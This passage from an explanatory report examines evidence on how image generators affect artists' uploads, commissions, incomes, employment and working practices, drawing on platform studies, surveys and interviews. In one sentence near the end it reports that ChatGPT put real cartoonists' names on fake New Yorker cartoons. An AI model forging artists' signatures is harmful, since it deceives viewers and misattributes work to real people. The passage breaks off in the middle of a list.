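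Better evidence of competition comes from fan art, which makes up most of Pixiv. For each big franchise, such as Pokémon or the video game *Genshin Impact*, the researchers divided the monthly number of generated illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. Illustrators lost more where this ratio was higher. At a ratio of 0.5, or one new generated picture for every two illustrations previously posted, the fitted trends imply that a franchise's illustrations lost about 45% more of their bookmarks than those of a franchise with no generated pictures, and that its illustrators cut their uploads by about a further 7%. The statistical evidence is very strong for bookmarks but weaker for uploads (p = 0.075). The researchers compared illustrators with comic artists who drew the same franchise, so a franchise's declining popularity wouldn't explain either result.

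The 15% of illustrators whose usual tags were most popular among generator users moved away from those tags. Before the launch, about a fifth of their tags were among the 10% of tags that generated posts later took over most heavily, and this share fell by about 3 percentage points relative to other illustrators. They may have been trying to escape crowded search results rather than changing what they drew, since an artist can drop the tag "black hair" without changing the hair. The illustrators whose franchises were most affected also spread their work a little more widely, adding about 0.06 franchises a month, or one extra franchise for every 17 illustrators.

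### When generators can draw comics

Kim and colleagues could use comic artists as a comparison group only because the generators of 2022 were very bad at comics, which current generators produce far better.

Repeating the study today with the same two groups could therefore give a misleading answer. Suppose generators now reduce illustrators' uploads by 20% and comic artists' uploads by 15%. The difference-in-differences estimate would be a fall of only about 6% (0.80/0.85 = 0.94). A smaller estimate might then mean that the effect had spread to comics rather than faded. Researchers will need to compare illustrators with people whose work is still hard to replace, such as potters, but it will be harder to find a group that is both unaffected and otherwise similar.

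Comic artists probably have more to fear than they did in 2022. They are also more commercial than illustrators (9% met the study's definition, compared with 2% of illustrators), and on Pixiv the commercial illustrators cut back most. But a comic needs a plot, and readers who have followed a series for years may care who continues it, so the artist of a long-running series could lose less than someone who posts single portraits of a popular character.

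The 10.1% figure for illustrators covers the first six months of a technology that has since improved enormously, so the effect could now be larger. It could also be smaller, because in May 2023, just after the period studied, Pixiv restricted mass uploads of generated work and changed how viewers could filter it out, which may have returned some of the illustrators' audience.

### Withholding work

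Artists may also post less because they don't want developers to have their pictures. These artists could still find an audience but choose to keep their work off a site, whereas artists whom generators have outcompeted would post more if enough people looked or paid.

When human artists upload fewer pictures, it can be hard to tell from upload counts whether viewers are turning to generated pictures or artists are withholding their work. If viewers are turning to generated pictures, each remaining human-made picture should get less attention, and artists should have trouble on every site where generated work is common. If artists are withholding their work, the fall should be limited to the site they think is giving it away, and it can begin before any generated pictures appear.

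On 11 November 2022, DeviantArt, one of the oldest and largest art-sharing sites, launched an image generator called DreamUp and by default included everyone's artworks in the training data, which gave members an obvious reason to withhold work. After protests, it reversed the default two days later. In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2024) compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 craft artists, who post photographs of their jewelry, dolls and woodwork. DeviantArt had featured work by all the artists in both groups in its daily selection, and none of them had tagged any work as AI-generated.

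After the launch, the digital artists posted 21% fewer works relative to the craft artists. A second statistical method gives a fall of 12%, which isn't statistically significant, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. The data leaves out artists who deleted their accounts before Lin collected it, which probably makes the estimates too low.

Almost 1,500 of these artists also had professional accounts on Instagram. The digital artists among them posted 24% less on DeviantArt, with no significant change in their posting on Instagram. Lin also found no clear fall in views or downloads per work on DeviantArt, and concluded that the artists were holding work back because of DreamUp rather than losing out to generated pictures.

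The Instagram result supports this explanation, but the evidence on attention is too imprecise to add much. The best estimate for views is a rise of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 24% to a rise of about 37%, so a loss of attention nearly as large as the one on Pixiv could have gone undetected. Favorites and comments per work fell significantly by one of the two methods, but Lin attributes this decline to a few extremely popular works.

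Artists didn't seem to be saving their best work for elsewhere. Works they posted on both sites had always attracted more likes on Instagram than those posted only there, and this gap didn't change after DreamUp arrived. Artists whose work was often downloaded also cut back about as much as other artists did.

Lin also cites a study by Huang, Fu and Ghose (2023) of LOFTER, another art-sharing site that added a generator. Artists there published 40 to 50% fewer works, and their output didn't return to its earlier level after the site removed the generator. If they had only been avoiding competition from that tool, some of them should have come back.

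The clearest case of artists withholding work comes from the photo-sharing site Unsplash, because photographers there began to react before the public had any good image generators. In the summer of 2020, Unsplash released 25,000 of its roughly 6 million pictures as a dataset for AI research. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers whose pictures were in the dataset with others whose pictures weren't. The photographers in the dataset later uploaded about 40% fewer new pictures, and more of them left the site, according to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, an account from Esade, the business school where one of the researchers works.

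Visitors to Unsplash could already download the pictures for free, so the artists couldn't have been protecting their sales there. They also didn't move their work to Instagram, where their activity stayed about the same. The reaction was stronger among professionals and people with more pictures in the dataset. It grew after Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, when competition may also have begun to contribute.

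Peukert and colleagues did not ask the photographers why they stopped, so the idea that photographers were withholding their work is an inference from the pattern. But it fits another finding Esade reports, that photographers in the dataset were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that explicitly keeps pictures out of AI training. The release also reduced the variety of new pictures on Unsplash by an estimated 4% over three years, which leaves developers with less varied pictures to train on.

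In Goldberg and Lam's data, the number of people offering non-AI pictures fell by 16% in the six months between the marketplace's announcement and the start of its new policy. Generated pictures could hardly have taken many of their buyers yet. Some sellers may have withheld their work in protest, while others may have left because they expected to lose to the new competition. One seller asked on a forum, "How can we compete?"

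What would help artists also depends on whether they are withholding work or losing their audience. If a site promised to keep pictures out of training data and artists believed it, they might post some of the work they had withheld. The promise would do little for an illustrator whose viewers have switched to images from an already trained generator.

### Why the estimates differ

| Site | Who was exposed | Comparison group | Change in non-AI work posted |
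|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-image marketplace | Sellers in markets open to generated pictures | Sellers of brand pictures | 20% fewer |
| Pixiv | Illustrators | Comic artists | 11% fewer |
| DeviantArt | Digital artists | Craft artists | 21% fewer |
| Unsplash | Photographers in the training dataset | Photographers outside it | About 40% fewer |

The Pixiv figure here is 11% rather than 10.1% because it excludes the few generated pictures by established artists. The difference between Pixiv and DeviantArt may not be real, because DeviantArt's confidence interval, about 6% to 34%, covers most of the plausible range for Pixiv.

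Kim and colleagues argue that some of the larger estimates come from studying unusually successful people. Editors had picked out work by the DeviantArt artists and the Unsplash photographers, while the Pixiv data cover everyone, including the many people who post one drawing a month. Since the most prolific illustrators on Pixiv cut back most, a study of only those illustrators would have found a larger effect. This can't fully explain the larger estimates, though, because even the top 1% reduced their uploads by only about 15%.

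The artists were also reacting to different things. The generator that affected Pixiv came from another company, so leaving Pixiv would not have punished the generator's makers. DeviantArt built a generator into its site and offered up its members' work without asking them, and Unsplash handed over its photographers' pictures. People angry with a site can easily stop posting there, and Unsplash photographers lost no sales by doing so. The 40% is therefore better evidence of how photographers respond to the use of their work without consent than of how many of them generators will drive out of photography.

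The comparison groups also have different weaknesses. Photographers outside the Unsplash dataset knew that their pictures might be in the next one. If some of them also held back, the true effect is larger than 40%. On the stock marketplace, photographers who stopped uploading pictures of tennis balls may have switched to branded shops. That would raise uploads in the comparison group and make the fall in non-AI work look larger than it was. When Goldberg and Lam compared each open market mainly with the brand markets least like it, where such switching is less likely, the fall in non-AI uploads was 13% instead of 20%. When they matched markets by earlier sales, uploads and number of sellers, it was 30%.

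Estimates of how many established artists use AI also vary widely between studies. On DeviantArt, 11% of the featured artists had tagged at least one work as AI-generated, compared with 0.5% or less on Pixiv. But Kim and colleagues counted only Pixiv users who posted mostly generated work, and their data end in March 2023, while Lin's DeviantArt data run to the end of that year. AI led some artists to hold back work, but the established digital artists on DeviantArt who used it published 55 to 60% more than before.

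### What uploads leave out

Kim and colleagues' data don't show whether artists' incomes or employment changed. The data don't include earnings, and many artists make their money on other sites. An illustrator who posts less because she has more commissions than she can handle looks the same in these data as one who has taken a job in a warehouse.

The stock marketplace data come closest to measuring income, because the marketplace pays sellers a third of the net price of each license and charges the same price for every picture. Sales of non-AI pictures fell by about 32% and the number of people offering them fell by about 22%, which implies roughly 12% fewer sales per remaining seller. Sales also became more concentrated, so the typical seller probably did worse than that. But some sellers may also have uploaded generated pictures and earned more in total. The researchers also could see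 only whether a picture had sold at least once, not how often.

The number of uploads does not measure welfare, the economic term for how well off people are overall. A painting that took a month counts as one upload, and so does one of fifteen quickly generated images. A drawing that an artist keeps off the platform is missing from the count, just like one that nobody made, even though it may be on Instagram. An amateur who makes fewer pictures could be worse off for losing a pleasure or better off for having more free time.

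Buyers on the stock marketplace probably gained, since they chose generated pictures over others at the same price. A full account would weigh this gain against the losses of the people who left the marketplace and of buyers who wanted a non-AI picture and now had more to search through. Goldberg and Lam do not make that calculation, but they think their results may support some payment to the people whose pictures developers use for training.

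## Jobs, commissions and incomes

Whether artists are losing paid work depends on what is counted. A generator can take over part of an illustrator's work, a whole commission, a salaried job or, in the extreme case, most of an occupation, and these losses appear in different data.

| What the generator replaces | Example | Where the loss would appear |
|---|---|---|
| A task | The publisher sends the illustrator a generated rough sketch, and she paints the cover | Surveys about working methods, hours and fees |
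| A commission | The publisher generates the cover and hires nobody | Posts on freelance sites, surveys about lost work |
| A job | The publisher dismisses its in-house cover designer | Payroll statistics |
| An occupation | Far fewer people make a living from illustration | National data on occupations and earnings |

Suppose an illustrator usually gets 20 commissions a year at £500 each. She loses two of them to generators and finds one new client, so her income falls by 5%. If surveyed, she'll truthfully say that she has lost work to AI, but national statistics will still count her as an illustrator earning nearly what she did before. The number of creative jobs can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as when two publishers that have never used a generator merge and dismiss a designer.

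### Posts and prices on freelance sites

Clients post work on freelance sites, so a fall in posts is a fairly direct sign of lost commissions. *Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found that posts for image-creation work on a large international site fell by 17% after image generators arrived. The figure isn't specific to illustrators, because the category includes graphic design and 3D modelling, according to Workplace Insight's *GenAI is already driving down demand for freelancers*. Posts for writing and coding fell by 21% within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, relative to work that depends more on manual skills.

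The data cover 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, as The Decoder reports, so they don't cover the generators of the last three years. The losses were still growing when the data ended. When the researchers split their nine months of results into three-month periods, openings fell further in each one, according to Fast Company (2024).

When posts fall by 17%, income may fall by a different amount. Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining posts for work exposed to ChatGPT were more complex and offered higher pay. Average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. If a site has six jobs at £100 and four at £500, the average is £260. If three of the £100 jobs disappear, the average rises to about £329, but the freelancers as a group have lost £300. They also face more competition for each remaining job.

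Upwork, a large freelance site, later used its own data to study more than 130 categories of work. It found that AI was replacing some jobs but only in a narrow range of work, according to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025). Upwork makes its money from freelancing, so it has an interest in reassuring freelancers.

The number of commissions on the Chinese site Mihuashi appears to have grown while prices fell. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) studied about 197,000 orders there. On 6 October 2022, three days after NovelAI launched its anime generator, hackers leaked the model. People in China, who previously had little access to foreign generators, could now run one at home for free. The researchers compared orders for *tachie*, full-length drawings of an anime character, with orders for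 wallpaper, which they thought the leaked model was unlikely to do well.

They report that prices fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%. These figures can't all be right, because 121% more orders at 64% less each would reduce revenue by about 20%. The figures are logarithmic coefficients misread as percentages, a mistake also made in Goldberg and Lam's introduction. After conversion to percentages, prices fell by 47%, orders rose by 235% and revenue rose by 76%. An artist who still drew every picture by hand would have needed almost twice as many orders to earn the same amount.

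Most of the growth came from personal orders, in which the client can't use the picture commercially. Their price fell by 63%, and there were about 19 times as many of them. The price of commercial orders fell by only 9%, and their number rose by 48%. Artists who had joined Mihuashi before the leak completed 97% of the orders filled after it. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that established artists, rather than newcomers with generators, received most of the benefit.

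This is the most encouraging result for artists, but the evidence for it is weak. The data end in February 2023, less than five months after the leak. "Price" means the low end of the client's stated budget, and only about a third of orders ended in a completed picture. The comparison covers just two kinds of picture, so a popular new game or a change in the site's rules that autumn could be mistaken for an effect of the generator. A nineteenfold rise makes it likely that something besides the generator contributed. The paper reports its results as highly significant, but with only two categories, its method produces standard errors of practically zero almost regardless of the data.

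Even if the growth in total revenue is real, it doesn't show how many artists shared it or how long they worked for it.

### What illustrators report losing

In the Association of Illustrators' 2026 survey of British illustrators, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, 46% of the 549 respondents said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32% in 2025. More than half said their income from illustration had fallen over the past 12 months. These figures come from *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), an article in 新京报 (the Beijing News) that draws on coverage in The Bookseller.

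Some respondents knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate how much it would have paid. More than half of this group put their losses over the past year at £2,500 or more, 40% at £5,000 or more, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. These percentages describe only that group, not all respondents or illustrators in general.

The survey also found changes in the commissions that illustrators still get. Clients had sent 62% of respondents generated pictures as part of a brief or a board of visual references, and had asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw a generated picture. In such a commission, much of the idea comes from the generator and the illustrator carries it out, the reverse of the usual arrangement, in which a user has the idea and the generator makes the picture. Some 31% reported pressure to accept lower fees, and 27% had to work to shorter deadlines. Corrêa de Brito (2026)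 reports in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* that comic artists also lost work and took on jobs redrawing generated pictures.

The 549 illustrators chose to respond to an invitation that the association had opened to anyone working as an illustrator in the UK. In it, the association mentioned reduced fees, shorter deadlines and unauthorized use of artists' work, and said that decision-makers needed to understand what was happening. Illustrators who had lost work had more reason to respond than those who hadn't, so the 46% could be off by more than the margin of error for a random sample of that size, which is about 4 percentage points.

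The rise from 32% to 46% is also hard to interpret. The question appears to be whether respondents have ever lost work to AI, and the answer can change from no to yes but not back. The percentage would therefore keep rising even if the same number of commissions went to generators each year. If the two surveys reached similar people, about a fifth of those who hadn't lost work by 2025 lost some in the following year. The Bookseller reported that an earlier Society of Authors survey had found that a quarter of illustrators had lost work, but that survey reached a different group of people.

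Respondents can underestimate or overestimate how much work they have lost to AI. If a publisher uses a generator without first approaching an illustrator, she can't report the lost commission. She may also blame AI when a client has run out of money. The association's report warns against attributing all of illustrators' difficulties to AI, because the economy is weak and creative budgets have been shrinking for a long time.

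Lost commissions may be a poor guide to photographers' incomes. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports on a survey of British photographers by the Association of Photographers, which got about 600 responses from an estimated 3,000 members. Although 58% had lost work to AI, respondents' income had risen by 10% in a year. Some may have replaced the lost work with better-paid jobs, or a few high earners may have raised the average.

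The 20% response rate also leaves a lot of uncertainty. The true figure for the membership would be about 12% if none of the members who didn't respond had lost work, and about 92% if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey can't show where the figure falls between them.

### Artists' earnings in national statistics

National statistics don't depend on who chooses to answer a trade body's survey. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) uses American data from 2017 to 2024. The data come from a survey of employers, which covers payroll jobs, and a much larger survey of households, which also includes self-employed people.

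The study ranks artistic occupations by exposure, roughly the share of their tasks that a language model could do or substantially help with. A high score doesn't mean a model will replace that share of the work, since helping counts too. Makridis then compares more and less exposed occupations year by year, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Earnings in the more exposed occupations didn't fall behind through 2023. The estimated effects are close to zero, and some are slightly positive. Employment in these occupations grew more slowly in 2023 in some versions of the analysis but not in others. Slower hiring is a plausible early sign of harm, because companies can stop hiring or commissioning people well before they cut anyone's wages.

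Exposure was more closely related to hours than to earnings. This may be because artists now go through more versions and revisions without getting paid more. If so, their pay per hour has fallen even though their annual earnings look stable.

The exposure index measures what language models can do, which is a serious limitation for studying people who make pictures. Writers and editors work largely with text, while illustrators mainly draw, so illustrators could get a low score even though image generators affect them directly. If writers scored high, illustrators scored low, and AI reduced the earnings of both by 10%, comparing the two groups would show no effect. The study is better evidence about artists who work with words than about those who make pictures.

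Average earnings can also hide losses among people who leave. An illustrator who takes a job in a warehouse no longer counts as an artist, and if she earned less than average, the average for the rest goes up. Still, the results are evidence against a sudden collapse in artists' pay in the first year after ChatGPT's release. Makridis interprets them as an early change in tasks and does not rule out larger effects later. Gallup finds that artists use AI mainly in the early stages of creative work, such as coming up with ideas.

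### The 200,000 lost creative jobs

In September 2026, news sites reported that the United States had lost more than 200,000 creative jobs since 2022. Wilkins (2026), in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, attributed the losses to AI. The number comes from the economist Joseph Politano's newsletter article *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026), which used official employment data. But Politano wrote that it is extremely difficult to prove how many of the losses were due to AI.

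More than 100,000 of the lost jobs were in film and television and more than 70,000 in publishing. That leaves roughly 30,000 across the other industries counted, including broadcasting, streaming and graphic design. Film studios and publishers employ illustrators, but also camera crews, accountants and reporters. The total is therefore weak evidence of how many people who make pictures have lost their jobs.

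The timing of the fall in film jobs suggests that AI didn't start it. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, employment in American film and video production peaked at 289,000 in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, when the public image generators were only a few months old. It had fallen to about 185,000 by February 2026. Axios (2026) attributes the film industry's difficulties to the end of the streaming boom, mergers and the move of production out of the United States. Newspapers and magazines had been losing jobs for decades before image generators appeared.

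AI could still have made the decline worse. Politano thinks the clearest sign of its influence is that every part of the digital arts industry has lost jobs while in-person entertainment has kept growing. We would expect this pattern if generators were replacing people, but also if audiences were moving to social media, which competes more directly with films and magazines than with concerts. A better test would compare jobs within one industry, such as those of concept artists and set builders at the same film studios.

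Payroll figures like these also leave out most freelancers. In the UK's creative industries, employee jobs fell by 31,000 in 2024 while self-employed roles rose by 21,000, according to Bristol Creative Industries' *Creative industries sees drop in employee jobs and rise in self-employed roles* (2025). The total therefore fell by 10,000, about a third of the fall that a count of employees alone would have shown. But the 21,000 new roles shouldn't be treated as full replacements, because a designer who loses a salary and picks up an occasional commission also counts as self-employed.

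More specific job counts also leave the cause unclear. Employment at British creative advertising agencies fell by 14.3% in the year to September 2025, while employment at agencies that plan and buy advertising space grew by 2.4%, according to The Media Leader's *Agency employment declines 6.8% as creative roles hollowed out*. This pattern is consistent with AI replacing creative workers, but large agency groups were also merging at the time.

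### Who loses first

The evidence of losses is strongest for artists who do cheap, simple work. Job posts for image work fell on the site that Demirci and colleagues studied. Zhu, one of the researchers, suspects that AI mainly takes short, simple jobs, according to The Hustle's *AI is coming for your online freelance jobs*. On Mihuashi, cheap personal orders multiplied, but their prices fell much more than those of commercial orders. An artist who draws simple pictures by hand could therefore lose the commission on the first site and most of the fee on Mihuashi.

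Zhang and colleagues suggest that clients on Mihuashi still needed artists because the generators of 2022 couldn't make small changes in response to feedback. Current generators can, so many of those clients may no longer need to hire anyone. This is an inference from what the software can do, and confirming it would require newer order data.

Commissions for stand-alone pictures are probably more vulnerable than long projects with recurring characters. One study found that sales of non-AI stock images fell after generated ones entered the market, and another found that illustrators on Pixiv reduced their output relative to comic artists. But neither study measured artists' total incomes, so it's an inference that commissions for single pictures disappear first. The difference may also be shrinking, because generators have become much better at keeping characters consistent.

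The claim that beginners lose first has the least direct support, because none of these studies follows artists' incomes from the start of their careers. It's plausible because beginners often depend on small commissions, and clients with many applicants can choose someone with a longer record. *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Florida, an urbanist, similarly expects AI to take what he calls "grind-out jobs". On Pixiv, however, the less productive half of illustrators posted slightly more after the generator arrived, while the most prolific cut back. This is a reason not to assume that newcomers always suffer most, although posting more doesn't necessarily mean earning more.

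If beginners lose the small commissions, statistics on the whole occupation may take years to show it. Established illustrators would keep working, and average earnings could rise as fewer low-paid beginners joined them. The number of illustrators would fall only later, when the established ones retired and too few people had gained the experience to replace them.

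## How artists' own work has changed

People often say that image generators turn artists into curators or directors. Putri and colleagues interviewed 15 artists and designers who work with generators, who described their role as curatorial and their process as a kind of dialogue. Because the sample included only people who had already taken up generators, a bias that Putri and colleagues acknowledge, the description may not fit artists in general.

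An illustrator who generates forty images of a lighthouse and keeps one is working like a curator, who chooses among works that other people have finished. An illustrator who plans the whole cover and has a generator fill in the sky is closer to a film director, who decides what a scene should convey, watches the actors try it, and asks them to do it again differently.

Artists can delegate work to a generator, select from its output, or refuse to use it. Delegation means giving the generator a task the artist would otherwise do, such as painting a background, while staying responsible for the whole picture. Selection means choosing which of several generated pictures to keep. Refusal can apply to all of an artist's work, to one client's work, or to one part of a picture. On a single cover, an illustrator might delegate the sky, select one of twenty versions of it, and refuse to use the generator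 for the laid table in the foreground.

### Seventeen painters over five years

The most detailed evidence of how artists change their minds about image generators comes from China. In *Where Does the Human End?*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 digital painters once a year from 2021 to 2025. Eleven worked professionally, for game studios, publishers or design firms, and six painted as a hobby. The researchers asked the same questions every year and kept each interview as a record of that year, so a painter's views in 2025 couldn't alter the record of what she had said in 2022. Thirteen painters took part in all five years, and 14 took part in 2025.

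In 2021, generative AI mostly meant avatar apps, style filters and Photoshop's retouching features. One painter in the study, P3, treated it as a toy. A year later, generated pictures had spread across social media and art forums, and many of the painters were calling them garbage or soulless collages. P5 objected that a generator doesn't observe anything. When she draws a forest, she bases it on a place she has been to, with its particular light, whereas a generator computes what a forest statistically looks like. She called this "retrieval", a loose description of how diffusion models work, but her point about observation doesn't depend on that word.

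Other objections in 2022 were about ownership. P14, a hobbyist, asked what her signature would mean if people couldn't tell the difference. P2, an illustrator, said AI was stealing her future opportunities by borrowing from her drawings without asking. Meng and colleagues call this phase protective resistance.

Between 2022 and 2024, several painters started to delegate parts of their work to image generators. P2 generated backgrounds. P15 had a generator turn a general idea into a rough sketch, which he used to discuss the idea with a client. P10, who became a professional during the study, had felt out of touch in 2022 when his colleagues kept posting generated drafts in their group chat. By 2024 he said a generator needed a minute for what took him ten days. He still believed his own work looked better, "but that doesn't matter".

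These painters used generated material inside pictures they were still making, so they hadn't become curators. They made the final choices and corrections, and remained responsible for what the client received. A painter could generate backgrounds under a deadline and still deny that AI could be an author, and objections about copyright lasted through all five years. Professionals seem to have delegated more readily than hobbyists, who had no deadlines and were free to stay skeptical.

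### Dividing the work stage by stage

Meng and colleagues call the painters' arrangements agency partitioning, which means dividing the tasks, responsibilities, values and claims in a work between the person and the AI. Repartitioning means changing that division later. The idea is useful because it replaces the question of whether an artist uses AI with narrower ones. An illustrator can let a generator draw the sea (a task), still answer to the publisher if the sea looks wrong (a responsibility), and sign the cover as her own (a claim). She may also have to settle what the delegated work is worth and whether other illustrators will accept it.

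P6, for example, divided the work with AI for reasons other than saving time. By 2025 she used it for backgrounds, color references and sometimes a rough layout, but never for a character's face, because the face holds the expression and personality. If AI designed the face, she said, she would feel she was "just approving someone else's work instead of drawing". The U.S. Copyright Office uses nearly the same comparison against Jason Allen, though P6 was describing how the work feels, not what the law protects.

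Some painters couldn't find a lasting way to divide the work between themselves and AI. In 2022 P8 worked in game art at a large company and thought his job was safe because his studio depended on composition, mood and narrative consistency, which he believed AI couldn't manage. By 2025 he had left and changed his mind. P4, a design student, had called generated pictures "visual gibberish" in 2022. In his last interview he went through his skills one by one and said, "I just don't know where I fit." He thought AI could do composition and color and was close on line quality, and he was no longer sure about character design or visual storytelling.

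P8 and P6 had different reasons for choosing which work to keep doing themselves. P8 kept what generators did badly, which changes every time the software improves. P6 keeps drawing the face because that is what makes the picture hers, so a generator that draws excellent faces gives her no reason to stop, though an employer can still overrule her.

### From convenience to exploitation

Meng and colleagues followed several painters who at first praised AI's efficiency and later described it as exploitation. The most specific account came from P2, who in 2024 found it extremely convenient to generate backgrounds. In 2025 she said that one concept drawing a week used to count as fast at her company, and that she could now produce three or four a day for about the same pay. Her clients also asked for more options and more rounds of revision, since she was fast anyway.

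If she works five days a week, she now makes 15 to 20 drawings in the time one used to take, and her pay per drawing has fallen by more than 90%. The comparison is rough because the newer drawings may be less finished, and P2 had meanwhile moved from a small company towards private concept work. Still, it shows how delegating work to a generator can save an artist time but fail as a way of earning a living. Most of the benefit of P2's faster work went to her clients, who paid less for each drawing.

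P8 had earned about 7,000 yuan, apparently per month, when he worked in the industry. He said people he knew there were now being offered half that and were expected to use AI to make up the difference. Five of the 14 painters interviewed in 2025 reported lower salaries, fewer opportunities or unemployment. The interviews can't show how common such losses are, because the painters were few, all volunteers, and all from an industry that prizes speed. The study is much better evidence of how one person's view can reverse in a year or two.

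### Artists who refuse

In a larger survey, 88% of professional visual artists said they never use image generators in their work. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) reports the responses of 378 artists, including illustrators, graphic designers and tattoo artists, surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026. Most were in North America and Europe. Of the respondents, 99% dislike generative AI, nearly all of them strongly, and about 80% think they compete with it. 54% said it had reduced their income, while 43% gave a neutral answer.

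Since 12% use image generators at least occasionally and only about 1% don't dislike generative AI, almost all the users must dislike it. Some of them said that an employer had pressed them to use it or that a client was already using it. Others had tried generators willingly and stopped. One experimented with Midjourney during its test phase but gave it up after learning that the developers hadn't asked artists for permission. Avoiding AI also takes some continuing effort now that ordinary software includes it. One graphic designer hadn't updated Photoshop in a long time and still had to keep turning off new features.

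Whether artists can refuse to use AI depends a lot on who pays them. About a third of respondents said their bosses or clients encouraged its use, a third said they discouraged it, and a third said they did neither. The encouragement came mostly in formal employment. One respondent's former boss said employees who wanted a future in the company needed to embrace AI, although every department trying it had reported that it did some things much worse.

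Freelancers more often had clients who discouraged or banned AI because of worries about copyright, confidentiality, quality and reputation. A publisher that can't own the copyright in a generated image has a practical reason to forbid it. One illustrator who works in both publishing and advertising said that publishing clients enforced their bans strictly, while advertising clients were more relaxed. Another respondent warned that art directors blacklist anyone they catch using AI, so in some parts of the trade artists have to avoid it to get hired.

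The 99% is not an estimate for the whole profession. Jiang and colleagues found 35 respondents through a convention and trusted artists, and the other 343 through online communities, starting from the first author's own contacts. They checked the online recruits' portfolios or similar evidence, which confirms that the recruits are artists but not that they are typical. The invitation described a study of AI's effects on the workplace and offered no payment, so artists with a grievance had more reason to answer than those who quietly use Midjourney and know about the blacklists. The researchers acknowledge that their recruitment may have favored strong and negative views.

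### Why other surveys find wide adoption

Other surveys had very different results. In late 2025 the Strategic National Arts Alumni Project (SNAAP), based at the University of Texas at Austin, surveyed more than 2,000 arts and design graduates from over 100 American colleges. About half use AI professionally, according to Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI* (2026). Approval is higher than that in Adobe's *How creatives are thinking about AI* (2026), a survey by a company that sells AI tools to creative workers.

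| Survey | Who answered | Use | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 378 visual artists, mostly reached through artists' online networks | 15% ever use generative AI at work | 99% dislike it |
| SNAAP | Over 2,000 graduates in all arts and design fields | 52% use AI at work | 90% are skeptical of it |
| Adobe | Nearly 2,000 creative professionals and independent creators in the US, UK and Japan | 38% use AI daily | 86% say it has been positive for their work |

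The difference comes partly from what counts as use. Creative Bloq's *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* describes an architect in SNAAP's accompanying film who turns drawings into 3D models and a graphic designer who extends small images into large backdrops. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026) reports that artists also use language models to handle basic tasks and learn new things. An illustrator who has ChatGPT draft her invoices uses AI professionally, even if she draws every picture herself.

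But this can't be the main explanation. Jiang and colleagues also asked about generative AI of any kind, including text, and 85% still never used it at work. That leaves 15% who did, against 52% in the other survey. Most of the gap probably comes from who answered. SNAAP's graduates include architects, designers and performers, and Creative Bloq notes that illustrators and other visual artists were warier than the rest. People in senior roles also tend to be keener. Creative Bloq's *Survey finds 90% of creative business leaders think AI expands design possibilities* reports that 97% of such leaders are optimistic about AI's effect on design, while an art director in Jiang and colleagues' survey said that only the chief executive and the staff immediately below seemed to like it.

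The surveys' findings on attitudes are closer than the headlines suggest. If 52% of the arts graduates use AI and 90% are skeptical of it, at least 42% must be skeptical users, like P10. Adobe's question is also easier to answer favorably, because someone who dislikes image generators can still say that AI has been positive for their work if it saves them an hour of email. There is therefore little reason to infer from adoption figures that artists have welcomed the change, or from Jiang and colleagues' figures that hardly any artists use AI.

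Artists' use of AI may also reflect their circumstances. Joanna Woronkowicz, who led SNAAP's analysis, and her colleagues argue that the important inequality is partly about who has the time, training and working conditions to make AI useful. One advertising agency in the film employs someone to keep up with AI and teach everyone else, but an illustrator working alone has no such colleague.

### When the client brings the picture

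Artists who refuse generators still have to deal with generated pictures. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, 45% came across them in their practice every day, and some had clients who supplied generated images as a starting point. A client asked one artist in SNAAP's film to recreate a generated picture in her own style.

Waldman (2026) reports in *Tattoo artists beset by requests for unworkable AI pieces* that about 90% of the clients of Justine Proulx, a tattoo artist in Winnipeg, now bring her generated images that "aren't doable" as tattoos. Some clients made the images by feeding Proulx's own style into a generator. The images don't reflect what works on skin, so Proulx has to use her expertise to correct a design the client has already chosen instead of designing the tattoo herself.

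In these jobs, the client decides what picture to make and the artist carries out that decision. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) describes the overall change as redistribution rather than replacement. That may be right, but here the decision about what to make has moved to the client.

Some clients pay artists to remake AI-generated pictures they already like because they want a human being to have had a hand in them, as TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art* describes. Other clients want mistakes removed. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) reports that listings for cleaning up AI output have risen by 87%, though freelancers complain of low offers. Without the starting number of listings, that percentage doesn't show whether the work could support many people.

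### Proving that a person made it

Artists who refuse to use generators can still be accused of using them. A digital artist in Jiang and colleagues' survey had seen other artists falsely accused and now records the process of making most works as proof. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, mentions fan artists who make time-lapse videos for the same reason and also try to draw in a more distinctive style. Signatures are no longer much help as proof. May (2026), in *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well*, reports that ChatGPT has put real cartoonists' names on fake New Yorker cartoons.

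Among Chinese fans who commission anime-style characters, even process videos have lost credibility, because people believe that AI can fake those too. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026), in *But Can You Draw It Live?*, describe what has developed instead, a livestreamed drawing bet called an AI *duidu*:

1. Someone publicly accuses an artist of having used AI, and one side proposes a bet.
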